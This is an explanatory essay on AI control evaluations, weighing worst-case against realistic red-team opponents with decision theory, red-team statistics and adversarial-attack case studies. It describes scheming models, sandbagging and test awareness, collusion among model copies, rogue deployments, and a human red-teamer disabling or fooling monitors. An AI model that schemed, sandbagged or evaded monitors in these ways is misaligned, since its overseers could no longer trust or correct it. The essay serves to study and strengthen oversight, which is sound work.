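# How strong an opponent should AI control evaluations assume?

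## What is an AI control evaluation, and who plays the opponent?

AI control is the part of AI safety research that studies how to get useful work from an AI model when nobody can be sure of its intentions. Its characteristic test is the control evaluation, which measures whether a set of safeguards would prevent serious harm if the model were trying to cause it. These safeguards are external to the model and include limits on the files and machines it can reach, software that monitors its output, people who review its work, and procedures for shutting it off. The evaluator takes no position on whether the model actually has harmful intentions.

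Suppose a software company runs 200 copies of a model at once, and together they propose 1,000 changes to the company's code each working day. The company's engineers have time to read 50 carefully. A second, cheaper program, called a monitor, scores how suspicious each change looks. The engineers read the 50 with the highest scores, and the other 950 go into the product once they pass some automatic checks. Now suppose that in one change the model deliberately included a flaw that would let an outsider into customers' systems. How likely is the flaw to reach the customers?

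This imaginary company faces an ordinary decision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examine a similar one in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, where a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people must decide whether to let an AI coding agent write its product code. The danger they consider is scheming, a model's deliberate, concealed pursuit of goals its developers do not want. They expect such decisions to become more common.

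### Why the test assumes hostile intent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions that would all have to hold for people to lose control of an AI system: the system has the capability to undermine control, it has a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and its deployment environment gives it the opportunity. A control evaluation assumes the second condition. If p is the probability that the model attempts harm and q is the probability that an attempt succeeds against the safeguards, the probability of harm is p × q. The evaluator sets p to 1 and measures q.

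The main reason is that p is very hard to measure. A company could watch its model complete 10,000 coding tasks without one act of sabotage and still learn little about p, because a scheming model would have reason to behave well while it thought someone was watching. Models do notice tests. Bengio and colleagues reproduce reasoning text in which OpenAI's o3 raises the possibility that its task is a test and considers doing badly on purpose. They also describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that evaluation developers now count models' habit of finding loopholes in tests among their leading concerns, and that this habit makes test results less trustworthy.

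Ordinary security practice also supports this approach. A bank that requires two signatures on a large transfer is not accusing any of its clerks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's strategy in similar terms. Training should produce a model that pursues the intended goals, and a second line of defence should limit the damage "even if the model is misaligned". The paper proposes that this second line treat the model like an untrusted insider. Because the second line is meant for cases where training has failed, tests of it must not assume that the model is aligned.

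This assumption makes the result conditional. The company may learn that one sabotage attempt in ten would get through, but not how often its model would make one. An assessor who wants to estimate the whole risk has to consider motive too, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did in a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR gathered evidence separately on means, motive and opportunity, which are roughly the same three factors.

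### The red team's part

An evaluator can tell a model to sabotage a piece of code, but the model is then following instructions rather than scheming, and a real schemer would choose its own moment and method. Waiting for a real attempt is no better, since the harm could be severe. Shah and colleagues accept an "observe and mitigate" approach for many of the risks of a new technology, but reject it for harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, where the first observation may come too late.

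In a control evaluation, a red team plays the misaligned model. Red teams are groups that simulate an adversary to expose weaknesses, and organisations have used them since the 1960s. As Shah and colleagues describe it, the team prompts the model, or trains it further, to attempt a harmless stand-in for the real harm, and the evaluator observes how often it succeeds. The opponent is therefore usually a combination of people, who supply the intent and much of the strategy, and a model, which carries out the attack.

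In the coding company, the red team would have the model slip marked flaws into some of the day's 1,000 changes, in a copy of the system that no customer uses. The monitor and the engineers would then do their usual jobs. The evaluator measures the miss rate, which is the share of harmful changes that get past, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless changes that the safeguards flag or block. The engineers need to work as they would on a normal day, because their reviews are fallible. Bengio and colleagues note that people tend to trust automated systems more than is warranted, so the engineers may miss flaws in some of the 50 changes they read.

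The measured miss rate depends on both the safeguards and the red team's skill. A monitor and engineers that look excellent against a clumsy team may look hopeless against a brilliant one. To interpret the miss rate, readers need to know the opponent assumption, meaning what the opponent is assumed to know, be able to do and want.

Evaluators who test safeguards against human misuse also have to choose how strong an opponent to assume, but they know more about the likely attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers an AI assistant that novices might try to use to develop a pathogen. Its red team consists of contractors with a record of evading technical safeguards, who earn large sums when they succeed and have at least the resources and information that a novice would have. The evaluator can therefore specify a type of attacker and match or exceed it.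 In their plans for misuse testing, Shah and colleagues go further and suggest giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosening the safeguards. They do not claim that real attackers have these advantages. The advantages are meant to compensate for the red team's deadline, since a determined attacker may put in far more effort.

### Four parts of the opponent assumption

An opponent's strength has at least four parts, and an evaluator can set each separately.

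**Skill at the task** is how well the opponent can do the harmful thing itself. A worst-case setting assumes the model can write the most damaging flaw that the code allows and make it look like an honest mistake. A realistic setting assumes only what this model has managed under serious elicitation, which is the effort to bring out its best performance. If the model has little enough skill, safeguards may not be needed at all. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the inability argument, on which a system is safe enough because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The paper's sketch of such an argument uses a realistic setting with a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and for a substantial amount of further training. It requires a new argument once the model exceeds those allowances.

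A company that buys its model from someone else may struggle to set this part realistically. Barrett and colleagues observe that customers would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the model, which they could build into their own. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers do not currently supply one to customers.

**Knowledge of the safeguards** covers what the opponent knows about the monitor, the engineers and the rules that connect them. The worst-case opponent knows how the monitor scores every kind of change and the exact cut-off for human review on a given day. A realistic opponent knows what the model could have learned from its training data, from documents it can open at work, and from seeing which of its changes were sent back. The growing evidence that models recognise tests is only indirectly relevant,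 because a model can suspect it is being evaluated without knowing anything about how a particular company's monitor works.

**Coordination across instances** matters because the coding company faces 200 copies of its model. The worst-case setting treats all 200 as one player with one plan. If the monitor runs on a copy of the same model, it is part of the plan too, and Shah and colleagues ask that any argument relying on supervision hold up even then. In a realistic setting, the copies start separate jobs with separate memories and can communicate only through channels the company has given them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish collusion, which is secret cooperation, from miscoordination, where parties share a goal but fail to align their behaviour. The worst case assumes full collusion and no miscoordination. They also report that empirical evidence about collusion between AI agents remained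 limited in February 2026, so there is limited evidence for deciding how much coordination a realistic setting should assume.

**Patience, or consistency over time**, includes the ability to wait and the ability to carry out a long plan without a slip. Over 250 working days the company's instances propose 250,000 changes. The worst-case opponent behaves impeccably until the best opportunity among them appears, while a less patient one takes an early chance that is merely decent. For plans with many steps, small differences in reliability that hardly matter on a single task can decide whether the plan is a threat. If a plan needs 30 separate changes and a model has a 95 per cent chance of making each one without giving itself away, the whole plan stays hidden with probability 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 per cent, assuming the slips are independent. At 99 per cent per change the figure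 is 74 per cent, and for the worst-case opponent, which never slips, it is 100 per cent.

Realistic settings for this last part go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. They also wrote that the length of tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that rate would double again by September 2026.

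Most tests mix realistic and worst-case assumptions, intentionally or not. For example, if the company's red team gives the model it already uses a full description of the monitor, the opponent's skill is close to realistic but its knowledge is worst-case.

### The dispute and the two ways to be wrong

The field's founding work assumed the worst case, an opponent that fully knows the safeguards and makes the most harmful choice available. Later proposals tie the opponent's strength to the capabilities evaluators have measured in the model being tested. Both approaches assume hostile intent but differ on how competently the model would act on it.

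Those who favor assuming a worst-case opponent use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They also doubt that anyone can measure a model's weaknesses well enough to rely on them. Critics object that a company preparing for an opponent that does not exist will give up real work to do so.

In practice the two camps overlap. Shah and colleagues would give a misuse red team extra advantages, but they also say that their approach need not withstand arbitrarily capable systems. They plan for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next few increases in scale and leave the rest for later, because they assume that progress will not come in sudden jumps. METR's pilot is nearer the realistic end. METR asked whether the agents that the four companies were using internally in February and March 2026 could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running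 without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. This opponent was specific and limited, though METR expected it to become substantially stronger within months.

Each position guards against a different error. An evaluator who assumes too weak an opponent gets false reassurance. Suppose the coding company will use the model only if fewer than 1 in 100 sabotage attempts would succeed. Its red team succeeds in 1 in 200 attempts, so the company goes ahead. But if the model were scheming, it would succeed in 1 in 20, ten times the rate the company expects.

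If an evaluator assumes too strong an opponent, the company wastes or refuses useful work. Suppose the real model would get only 1 in 200 flaws past the monitor, but the red team plays a flawless opponent and gets 3 in 10 past it. The company responds by accepting only changes its engineers can read in full, which limits it to 50 a day when it could have accepted 1,000, or it stops using the model. Shah and colleagues concede more generally that research on future problems may produce precautions that turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary.

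Both errors are hard to notice afterwards. If the engineers miss a well-hidden flaw, their records won't show it, so false reassurance can last until someone exploits the flaw. The company can see the burden of caution in its daily count of changes, but it can't tell from that count whether the caution was excessive, because it would see a quiet year either way.

A single test can contain both errors. Suppose the company briefs its red team on every detail of the monitor but lets it play only one instance of the model at a time. If the real model would know little about the monitor but could act through many copies at once, the test overstates the danger from the model's knowledge and understates the danger from its copies. The company can't tell from the miss rate alone which error is larger.

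## Why assume the strongest possible opponent?

The case for assuming a worst-case opponent begins with game theory. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann published a theory of two-person games in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Two-player poker is such a game, and Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, describes how to reduce it to one choice on each side. Each player could write down in advance what to do in every situation, and the player's only choice would then be which plan to use. The same reduction covers a patient saboteur, because "behave well until the monitor's cut-off rises, then attack" is also a plan that could be written down in advance.

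### A ceiling on the loss

Suppose the coding company's engineers have time tonight to inspect either the payments code or the login code, but not both, and the model has hidden a flaw in one of them. An inspection always finds a flaw if there is one. The company loses 3 units if it misses a flaw in payments and 1 unit if it misses one in login. If the company always inspects payments, an opponent that knows this will hide the flaw in the login code, and the company loses 1. If it always inspects login, it loses 3.

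The company can do better by choosing at random what to inspect. Savage notes that the French mathematician Émile Borel was apparently the first to draw explicit attention to this possibility. Suppose the company inspects payments with probability 3/4 and login otherwise. A flaw in payments then escapes a quarter of the time, so the expected loss is 1/4 × 3 = 0.75. A flaw in login escapes three-quarters of the time, so the expected loss is 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. The opponent cannot push the expected loss above 0.75, even if it knows the odds.

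The opponent has a matching plan. If it hides the flaw in payments a quarter of the time, the company loses 0.75 on average whichever part it inspects. The lowest ceiling the company can set therefore equals the highest loss the opponent can force. Von Neumann's minimax theorem proves that these two figures coincide in every two-person game with a finite number of plans and exactly opposed interests, provided both players may randomise. If L(f, g) is the company's expected loss when it plays f and the opponent plays g, then

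min over f of max over g of L(f, g) = max over g of min over f of L(f, g).

The company can calculate its ceiling of 0.75 without predicting the opponent's behaviour. The ceiling holds whether the model is brilliant, stupid or choosing at random, and even if it wants something other than to hurt the company. Only the claim that the company can do no better depends on the model's interests being opposed to the company's. If the model cared only about the login code, the engineers could inspect login every night and lose nothing.

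The ceiling covers only the plans in the calculation, so a flaw in some third part of the product would invalidate it. It also holds only if "full knowledge of the safeguards" means knowing the odds of each night's draw but not the result. An opponent that saw the result would always use the part the engineers skipped. The company would then do best to inspect payments every night and accept a loss of 1.

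### Four rules, one table

The statistician Abraham Wald applied this reasoning to decisions in which the other player is Nature. His rule is called maximin when the table shows payoffs and minimax when it shows losses. Others soon proposed alternative rules, and Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared several rules by which axioms, or general conditions, each one satisfies.

The coding company's choice between three policies illustrates the differences. It can accept only the 50 changes a day that engineers can read in full, accept 600 with a strict monitor, or accept all 1,000 with a lenient one. Each entry is the value of the accepted work minus the expected harm, where one unit is the value of 50 sound changes. For simplicity, suppose that reading a change in full catches every flaw.

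| Policy | Clumsy opponent | Competent opponent | Worst-case opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strict monitor | 12 | 10 | −4 |
| Lenient monitor | 20 | 0 | −10 |

Four rules give three different answers.

| Rule | Read everything | Strict monitor | Lenient monitor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: highest minimum payoff | 1 | −4 | −10 | Read everything |
| Minimax regret: smallest maximum regret | 19 | 8 | 11 | Strict monitor |
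| Hurwicz: average of best and worst | 1 | 4 | 5 | Lenient monitor |
| Laplace: average of all columns | 1 | 6 | 3.3 | Strict monitor |

Regret, which Savage called loss, is the gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned against the same opponent. Against the clumsy opponent, reading everything earns 1 and the lenient monitor earns 20, so reading everything has a regret of 19.

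The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed his rule in 1951 for situations with too little evidence to assign probabilities. The decision-maker chooses a weight for the best case and gives the remaining weight to the worst. The table above uses equal weights. With a weight below about 0.31 on the best case, the company would read everything, and between 0.31 and 0.43 it would use the strict monitor. The lenient monitor's middle entry could be anything from −10 to 20 without changing the monitor's score. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains why Hurwicz could defend ignoring the middle entry. If it makes no difference which opponent goes with which payoff, or whether one opponent appears as one column or two, then (given two milder conditions) only the best and worst payoffs can matter. Arrow and Hurwicz, in *An optimality criterion for decision-making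 under ignorance*, treat such conditions as a description of complete ignorance.

Each rule has an awkward property. TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) list some of these, and they can be reproduced with the company's table. Suppose an insurer will pay the company 20 units if the worst-case opponent turns up, whichever policy it has chosen. The payment should not affect the choice, yet under both maximin and the Hurwicz rule the company switches to the strict monitor. Under minimax regret the payment changes nothing, but adding a policy that the rule would never select can change the choice. If the company adds a fourth policy of no monitoring at all, with payoffs of 30, −10 and −40, that policy has the largest regret of the four, yet the company switches from the strict monitor to the lenient one. Under Laplace's rule, the company could switch from the strict monitor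 to reading everything by listing the worst-case opponent five times under different names.

The slides recommend Wald's rule to people in charge of health, security or safety, though their own preference is for Laplace's.

### Opponents that choose

An opponent can look for the weakest point in a system's safeguards, which a natural hazard such as a flood cannot do. Suppose a system has 100 ways in and its safeguards block 99. Attempts made at random would succeed about 1 time in 100, but an informed opponent would choose the unblocked way in and succeed every time. Past break-in rates are also less useful for predicting future ones than past flood rates are for floods, because an opponent responds to a closed gap by trying another, while building a higher sea wall doesn't change the weather.

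Robbins (1951), reviewing Wald's *Statistical decision functions*, objected to treating Nature as a player against the statistician, since Nature hardly wants the statistician's loss to be large. Wald himself had called the attitude only "perhaps not unreasonable". Robbins's example was estimating how often a coin lands heads. The ordinary estimate is the share of heads observed, and the minimax estimate shifts that share slightly towards one half. With 10,000 tosses, the minimax estimate has the smaller expected squared error only if the true proportion lies between about 0.43 and 0.57, and even then the error is at most 2 per cent smaller. For a coin that lands heads one time in ten, the minimax estimate's expected squared error is about 2.7 times that of the ordinary estimate. Robbins found it very hard to believe that the minimax estimate was superior.

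A scheming model would choose when to act and what to target to suit its own goals, much as a poker player chooses how to play a hand. But its abilities come from training, and as with the result of a coin toss, nobody selected them to be the worst possible for this company's safeguards. Game theory therefore supports assuming that the model will make the best move available to it, but gives much weaker support to assuming that every move is available.

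### Arguments for the worst case in control evaluations

Improving the monitor afterward cannot undo some harms, such as an outsider using a hidden flaw to empty customers' accounts or cripple a hospital's systems.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, replied to this kind of reasoning in a critique of the philosopher John Rawls. In his example, a New Yorker has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Maximin compares only these worst outcomes, so the New Yorker must stay, however unlikely a crash and however good the Chicago job. The same rule would stop anyone from ever crossing a street. Harsanyi objected that a possibility can determine the whole decision no matter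 how little probability anyone gives it.

He conceded that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but only where maximising expected utility, which weights each outcome by its probability, would do as well or nearly as well. Severe harm can produce such a case. If the two negative entries in the company's table are multiplied by 1,000, to −4,000 and −10,000, all four rules favour reading everything. Even then, if the only other possibility were the competent opponent, the strict monitor would have the higher expected value for a company that put the chance of a worst-case opponent below roughly 1 in 450. Irreversible harm means that caution is justified at a lower probability, but the company still has to consider how likely a worst-case opponent is. The relevant probability is the chance that the model has the skill to find the weakest point in the safeguards, because a scheming model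 with that skill would exploit that point on purpose rather than by an unlikely accident.

A scheming model would have a motive to underperform on tests and hide its capabilities, which is a reason to distrust any low estimate of its skill. Schneier (2010), a security specialist, objects to arguments of this form in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*. He complains that worst-case thinking "validates ignorance" because it focuses on what people can imagine instead of what they know. He adds that it begs the question by requiring whoever proposes an action to prove the nightmare impossible.

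Savage made the complaint precise with an example. A person about to use a ladder wonders whether it is defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is defective. A free test catches 95 per cent of defective ladders and never condemns a sound one. Someone who follows the test and has a defective ladder loses 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 on average, which is worse than the loss of 1 from throwing it away. Under maximin, the person therefore throws the ladder away whatever the test shows, which Savage thought absurd. Under minimax regret, the test does affect the choice, because following it risks an average regret of only 0.45, against 2 for discarding a ladder that may be sound.

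A company that applied maximin to its model's skill would be in the same position. Tests of the safeguards would still matter, because they change the numbers in the table, but tests of the model would matter only if they ruled out the worst-case opponent altogether. A defender of the worst-case assumption can answer that a model, unlike a ladder, may have a motive to hide what it can do. That weakens the evidence from capability tests, but how much it does so is an empirical question.

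Models also improve after the test. A company may replace its model or give it better tools while still relying on the earlier result. In their safety case for an imaginary robot maker, Barrett and colleagues discuss how capability grows during the period the case covers. They also raise the problem of code already in shipped products, where shutting off the model comes too late. A result against a worst-case opponent remains valid when the model improves, but not when the safeguards change, for instance if the engineers have twice as many changes to read.

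One objection is that a few months of progress call for a safety margin, not the assumption of a perfect opponent. An evaluator could test against the present model and add a margin for the next one, as Buhl and colleagues propose for inability arguments. Schneier's first criticism applies here too, because worst-case thinking covers only half of a cost-benefit comparison and leaves out the work that a company forgoes every day. But setting a margin requires a forecast of progress, which maximin was meant to avoid, and an underestimate leaves the company exposed without warning.

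Finally, a fixed standard lets people compare results. If two companies each build their own "realistic" opponent, nobody can tell whether a difference in miss rates comes from the monitors or from the opponents. But a common standard can still rank the monitors in the wrong order. Suppose monitor X misses 30 per cent of a worst-case opponent's flaws and 2 per cent of a realistic one's, while monitor Y misses 25 per cent and 10 per cent. The worst-case test favours Y, although Y would miss five times as many of the realistic opponent's flaws as X. As with Robbins's coin, a small improvement in the worst case comes with worse results everywhere else. Publishing both miss rates would reveal this trade-off, but it would require a second test.

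### Where pessimism stops

The standard may not be very fixed either. A sufficiently powerful opponent could have tampered with the monitor, the logs or the program that counts the misses, and Barrett and colleagues list attacks on the assurance infrastructure among the ways harm could occur. An opponent with all of these powers defeats every set of safeguards, so testing against it doesn't help the company choose between them. Every evaluator therefore limits the opponent's assumed powers by trusting some machines, people and records.

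Schneier also points out that worst-case thinking can support either building a nuclear power plant or not building it, depending on which disaster people consider. The plant might melt down, but without it a country might run short of power and fall into anarchy. The coding company's choice can also depend on which disasters it considers. The current table includes no harm from slow work. If the company adds a column for a month in which attackers exploit old bugs and it urgently needs hundreds of fixes, with payoffs of −15 for reading everything, −1 for the strict monitor and 2 for the lenient one, it switches to the strict monitor under maximin.

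The best reply is that evaluators can justify where they stop assuming the worst, because it is easier to verify which machines a copy of the model can reach than how cunning the model is. They can assume the worst about its cunning and rely on evidence about the machines. Barrett and colleagues similarly require proof that each simplification in a safety argument is "true enough" for the decision. Accepting this reply means accepting that worst-case testing needs some judgement about what is realistic.

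### When the probabilities are uncertain

Harsanyi's alternative, expected utility, requires a probability for each kind of opponent, and an evaluator may not have a single figure for each. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, offer a rule for this situation, starting from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. People tend to prefer betting on urn A, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of drawing red from urn B can explain this, because red and black would both have to be less than 50 per cent likely.

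Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of probabilities for urn B and judge each bet by the lowest expected value in the set. If the share of black balls could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, the lowest expected value of a bet on either colour in urn B is $40, compared with $50 in urn A. They prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if by this rule. One condition is that a mixture of two equally attractive options is never worse than either, which allows for hedging. Another is that mixing each of two options with the same certain outcome does not reverse which one is preferred.

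The rule is equivalent to Wald's maximin if the set contains every possible probability distribution, and to expected utility if it contains only one. Suppose the coding company thinks the chance of a worst-case opponent is between 10 and 50 per cent, with the remainder split evenly between the clumsy and the competent one. At 50 per cent, the least favourable figure, the strict monitor is worth 3.5, compared with 1 for reading everything and 0 for the lenient monitor. The company therefore uses the strict monitor, and would go back to reading everything only if the top of its range rose above two-thirds. Harsanyi's remote possibilities no longer determine the choice, because a possibility that is unlikely under every distribution in the set gets little weight.

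The theorem does not specify which probabilities belong in the set, so much of the dispute about opponents is about the highest probability to include. One way to fill the set is to ask experts. Savage considered a rule for groups whose members disagree about probabilities. Each member estimates how much worse each act would be than their own favourite, and the group chooses the act for which the largest of these estimated losses is smallest. He called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion has the same influence whether one person holds it or fifty do. He imagined a single investigator applying it for a whole field, including every opinion that colleagues consider reasonable and excluding those they agree are absurd.

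The choice between these rules can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose 49 experts put the chance of a worst-case opponent at 10 per cent and one puts it at 70. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the company goes back to reading every change because of that one expert's estimate. Under Savage's rule, the company keeps the strict monitor if it must choose a single policy. The alarmed expert thinks this leaves the company half a unit worse off, while the other 49 think reading everything would leave it 8.5 units worse off.

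## Does a red team that plays to win find the worst case?

All the decision rules above need a payoff against the worst-case opponent. The coding company's table gave the strict monitor −4 against that opponent, but a real company would have to get that number from a red team. A red team can report only the best attack it found. If a better attack exists, the true worst-case payoff is lower than −4.

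Let m(a) be the miss rate that the safeguards would show against attack a over many repetitions, where an attack includes the choice of target and moment. Let A be the set of all attacks that the opponent assumption allows, and T the set that the red team tried. Every attack in T is also in A, so

max over a in T of m(a) ≤ max over a in A of m(a).

The red team estimates the left side, which is only a lower bound on the worst case on the right. "Worst-case" therefore describes what the team aims for, not what it is sure to find. In the game with the payments and login code, the opponent had two hiding places, and the company could work out the loss for each. But nobody can list every way to hide a flaw in a large body of code.

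This makes a red team much better at refuting a claim of safety than at supporting one. The company's limit is 1 successful attempt in 100. If the team finds an attack that succeeds 3 times in 10, the safeguards have failed, and more searching could only raise that rate. If its best attack succeeds 1 time in 500, the worst case could still be anything from 1 in 500 to certain success. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry, in which an attacker needs only one way past a defence while the defender must show that no attack can succeed.

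The inequality holds for true miss rates, but measured rates can be too high or too low. Suppose the team tries 20 attacks 20 times each, and each attack has a true success rate of 5 per cent. There is about a 4 in 5 chance that at least one attack will succeed three or more times, giving it a measured rate of at least 15 per cent. The team should therefore run its best attack again on fresh tasks before reporting a figure.

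Reporting only the best single attack leads to the opposite error. If one attack works on 10 tasks out of 100 and another works on a different 10, the best single attack has a success rate of 10 per cent, but an opponent that knew which attack to use on each task would reach 20 per cent. Athalye and colleagues, who studied attacks on image classifiers, suggest counting the best attack for each image separately. That method is right for an opponent with full knowledge, but it overstates the success rate of one that has to guess which attack will work.

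### When every attempt fails

If the red team never succeeds, the left side of the inequality is zero, which says nothing about the worst case. Statistics can still put a limit on how often the team's own kind of attempt would succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − s)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of s at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

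(1 − s)^n = 0.05, so s ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A hundred failures with no successes give an upper bound of 3 per cent, and 300 give 1 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require it when a trial records no case of a suspected side effect. The coding company would need about 300 failures and no successes to meet its limit of 1 in 100, and 3,000 to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000. One success in 200 attempts gives an upper bound of more than 2 per cent, which is above the limit of 1 in 100 even though the observed rate is only 0.5 per cent.

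Attempts are seldom as independent as the formula requires. If the 300 attempts are 60 ideas, each tried five times with changes that make no difference, then n is 60 and the bound is about 5 per cent. The bound also applies to an average over the targets the team chose. If only 10 of the 300 attempts targeted the login code, the bound for that code is 26 per cent, and a capable opponent could attack only that code.

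Even if attempts are perfectly independent, the rule covers only attempts of the same kind. If the earlier system had 1,000 ways to try instead of 100, and still only one was unblocked, a team picking at random would have a 74 per cent chance of failing 300 times in a row. It would then correctly report that its success rate is below 1 per cent, but that bound would not apply to an opponent who knows which way is unblocked. More attempts by the same team tighten the bound on that team's success rate. They are evidence about a better opponent only to the extent that they make the team more likely to have found what that opponent knows.

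So the red team's chance of finding an attack, if one exists, matters as much as the count. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three to researchers who review medical trials, but it similarly tells them to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm. Suppose an evaluator thinks a working attack is as likely to exist as not. If a team that would find such an attack 90 per cent of the time finds nothing, the probability that one exists falls to 9 per cent. If the team would find one only 20 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 44 per cent.

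Evaluators can check for a weak team. Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of a faulty attack on an image classifier. One is that the attack fails even when the attacker may alter the image without limit, which should be enough to fool any classifier. Another is that an attacker with full access to the classifier does worse than one with less. The coding company could run a similar check by switching off the monitor and having the engineers approve everything. If the team still cannot get a working flaw into the product, its earlier failures are little evidence of how good the monitor is. But passing such checks doesn't prove that a team is thorough.

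A red team's track record on other systems is better evidence. The programming-language researcher John Regehr used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate source code into instructions a machine can run. *The HACMS program* recounts that his tool found errors in the middle stage of every other compiler he tested but none in that stage of CompCert, even after about six years of processor time. Because the tool had found such errors in all the other compilers, its failure to find any in CompCert was some evidence that this stage was sound. CompCert also had a mathematical proof of correctness, and the bugs Regehr did find were in parts that the proof assumed were correct.

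A proof can supply the upper bound that a red team can't, but only for attacks its assumptions cover. In the US standards agency's competition for a new encryption standard, one candidate had "provable" security against some forms of attack. According to the agency's *Status Report on the First Round*, other researchers then attacked reduced versions of it with methods the proof didn't cover. The designers acknowledged that provable security is "not a panacea outside its domain of applicability". No comparable proof is available for a company whose safeguards include code reviews by engineers who get tired.

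### How confident claims have fared

A 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues gives one measure of how often better attackers overturn a reassuring result. They examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, excluding those with formal proofs. All nine were meant to stop an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked from fooling an image classifier with changes too small for people to notice. The standard attack calculates which small change to each pixel would push the classifier towards a wrong answer, then repeats the calculation many times. Seven of the defences relied on making that calculation fail, but left most of the classifier's mistakes in place, where other methods could find them. The researchers defeated six of those seven completely and one partly.

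One of these defences correctly classified 32.8 per cent of images under the strongest attack its designers tried. They had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found a computationally feasible way to achieve the same effect, and accuracy dropped to zero.

The two defences that survived both trained the classifier on attacks, and their results were modest. One classified 47 per cent of attacked images correctly, and the other 15 per cent, against smaller alterations. The second defence's designers had claimed only slightly more, because they had run a strong attack themselves. The sample is small, but the researchers drew it from all the defences of this type that the conference had accepted, so they did not select weak ones.

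KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, looked like a harder target. It plays far better than any person and learned by playing against itself, so it trained against an extremely strong opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat it. The first exploited a mistake about when to end the game. The researchers fixed that mistake and repeated the attack, and the new program led KataGo into a different blunder. Although this program loses to human amateurs, it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

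An excellent opponent can therefore miss a weakness that a specialist finds. In game theory, the most damaging opponent plays a best response, the strategy that does best against what the other side does. A best response to KataGo need not be good Go. A red team chosen for its programming skill could overlook a weakness in the same way. Wang and colleagues point out that a winning adversary gives only a lower bound on what a best response would achieve, which nobody can calculate exactly for a game with about 10^172 possible positions.

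Two years later, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. Training the program on examples of the known attack cut the original attacker's win rate to zero, but after some retraining against the repaired program, the attacker won 92 per cent of its games. Changing the program's neural network also failed, as a retrained attacker won 78 per cent of games.

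The third repair was an arms race of nine rounds, in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's training compute, then beat it 81 per cent of the time. That attacker won just 4 per cent of games when the defender's search was increased to 4,096 steps per move. But the attacker from the arms race's last round still won 42 per cent at 65,536 steps, so an evaluator who tested only the new attacker could have wrongly concluded that the problem was almost solved.

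These repairs were useful because they meant a successful attack took more resources. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, and they suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. If the coding company patches its monitor and reruns the old attacks, a miss rate of zero shows only that the patch works against those attacks. A fair test needs a red team that has studied the new monitor and can change its methods.

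The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

These percentages don't measure the chance that a scheming model would get past a company's safeguards. KataGo's attackers could query a copy of it as often as they liked and learn from every loss, whereas a model at work may get only one serious attempt before someone investigates. The results are good evidence that a low figure from a defence's own designers is a poor guide to the worst case, but much weaker evidence about what a particular model could do.

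### A person in the model's place

Neither a red team's best result nor a real model's success rate can exceed the worst case, but either could be higher than the other. The team may miss an attack that the model would find, or find one that the model could never carry out. An exercise at Anthropic in 2026 illustrates both possibilities.

A METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company, with access to internal systems, playing a misaligned model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. Yet METR concluded that current models would find this very hard. It also judged that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

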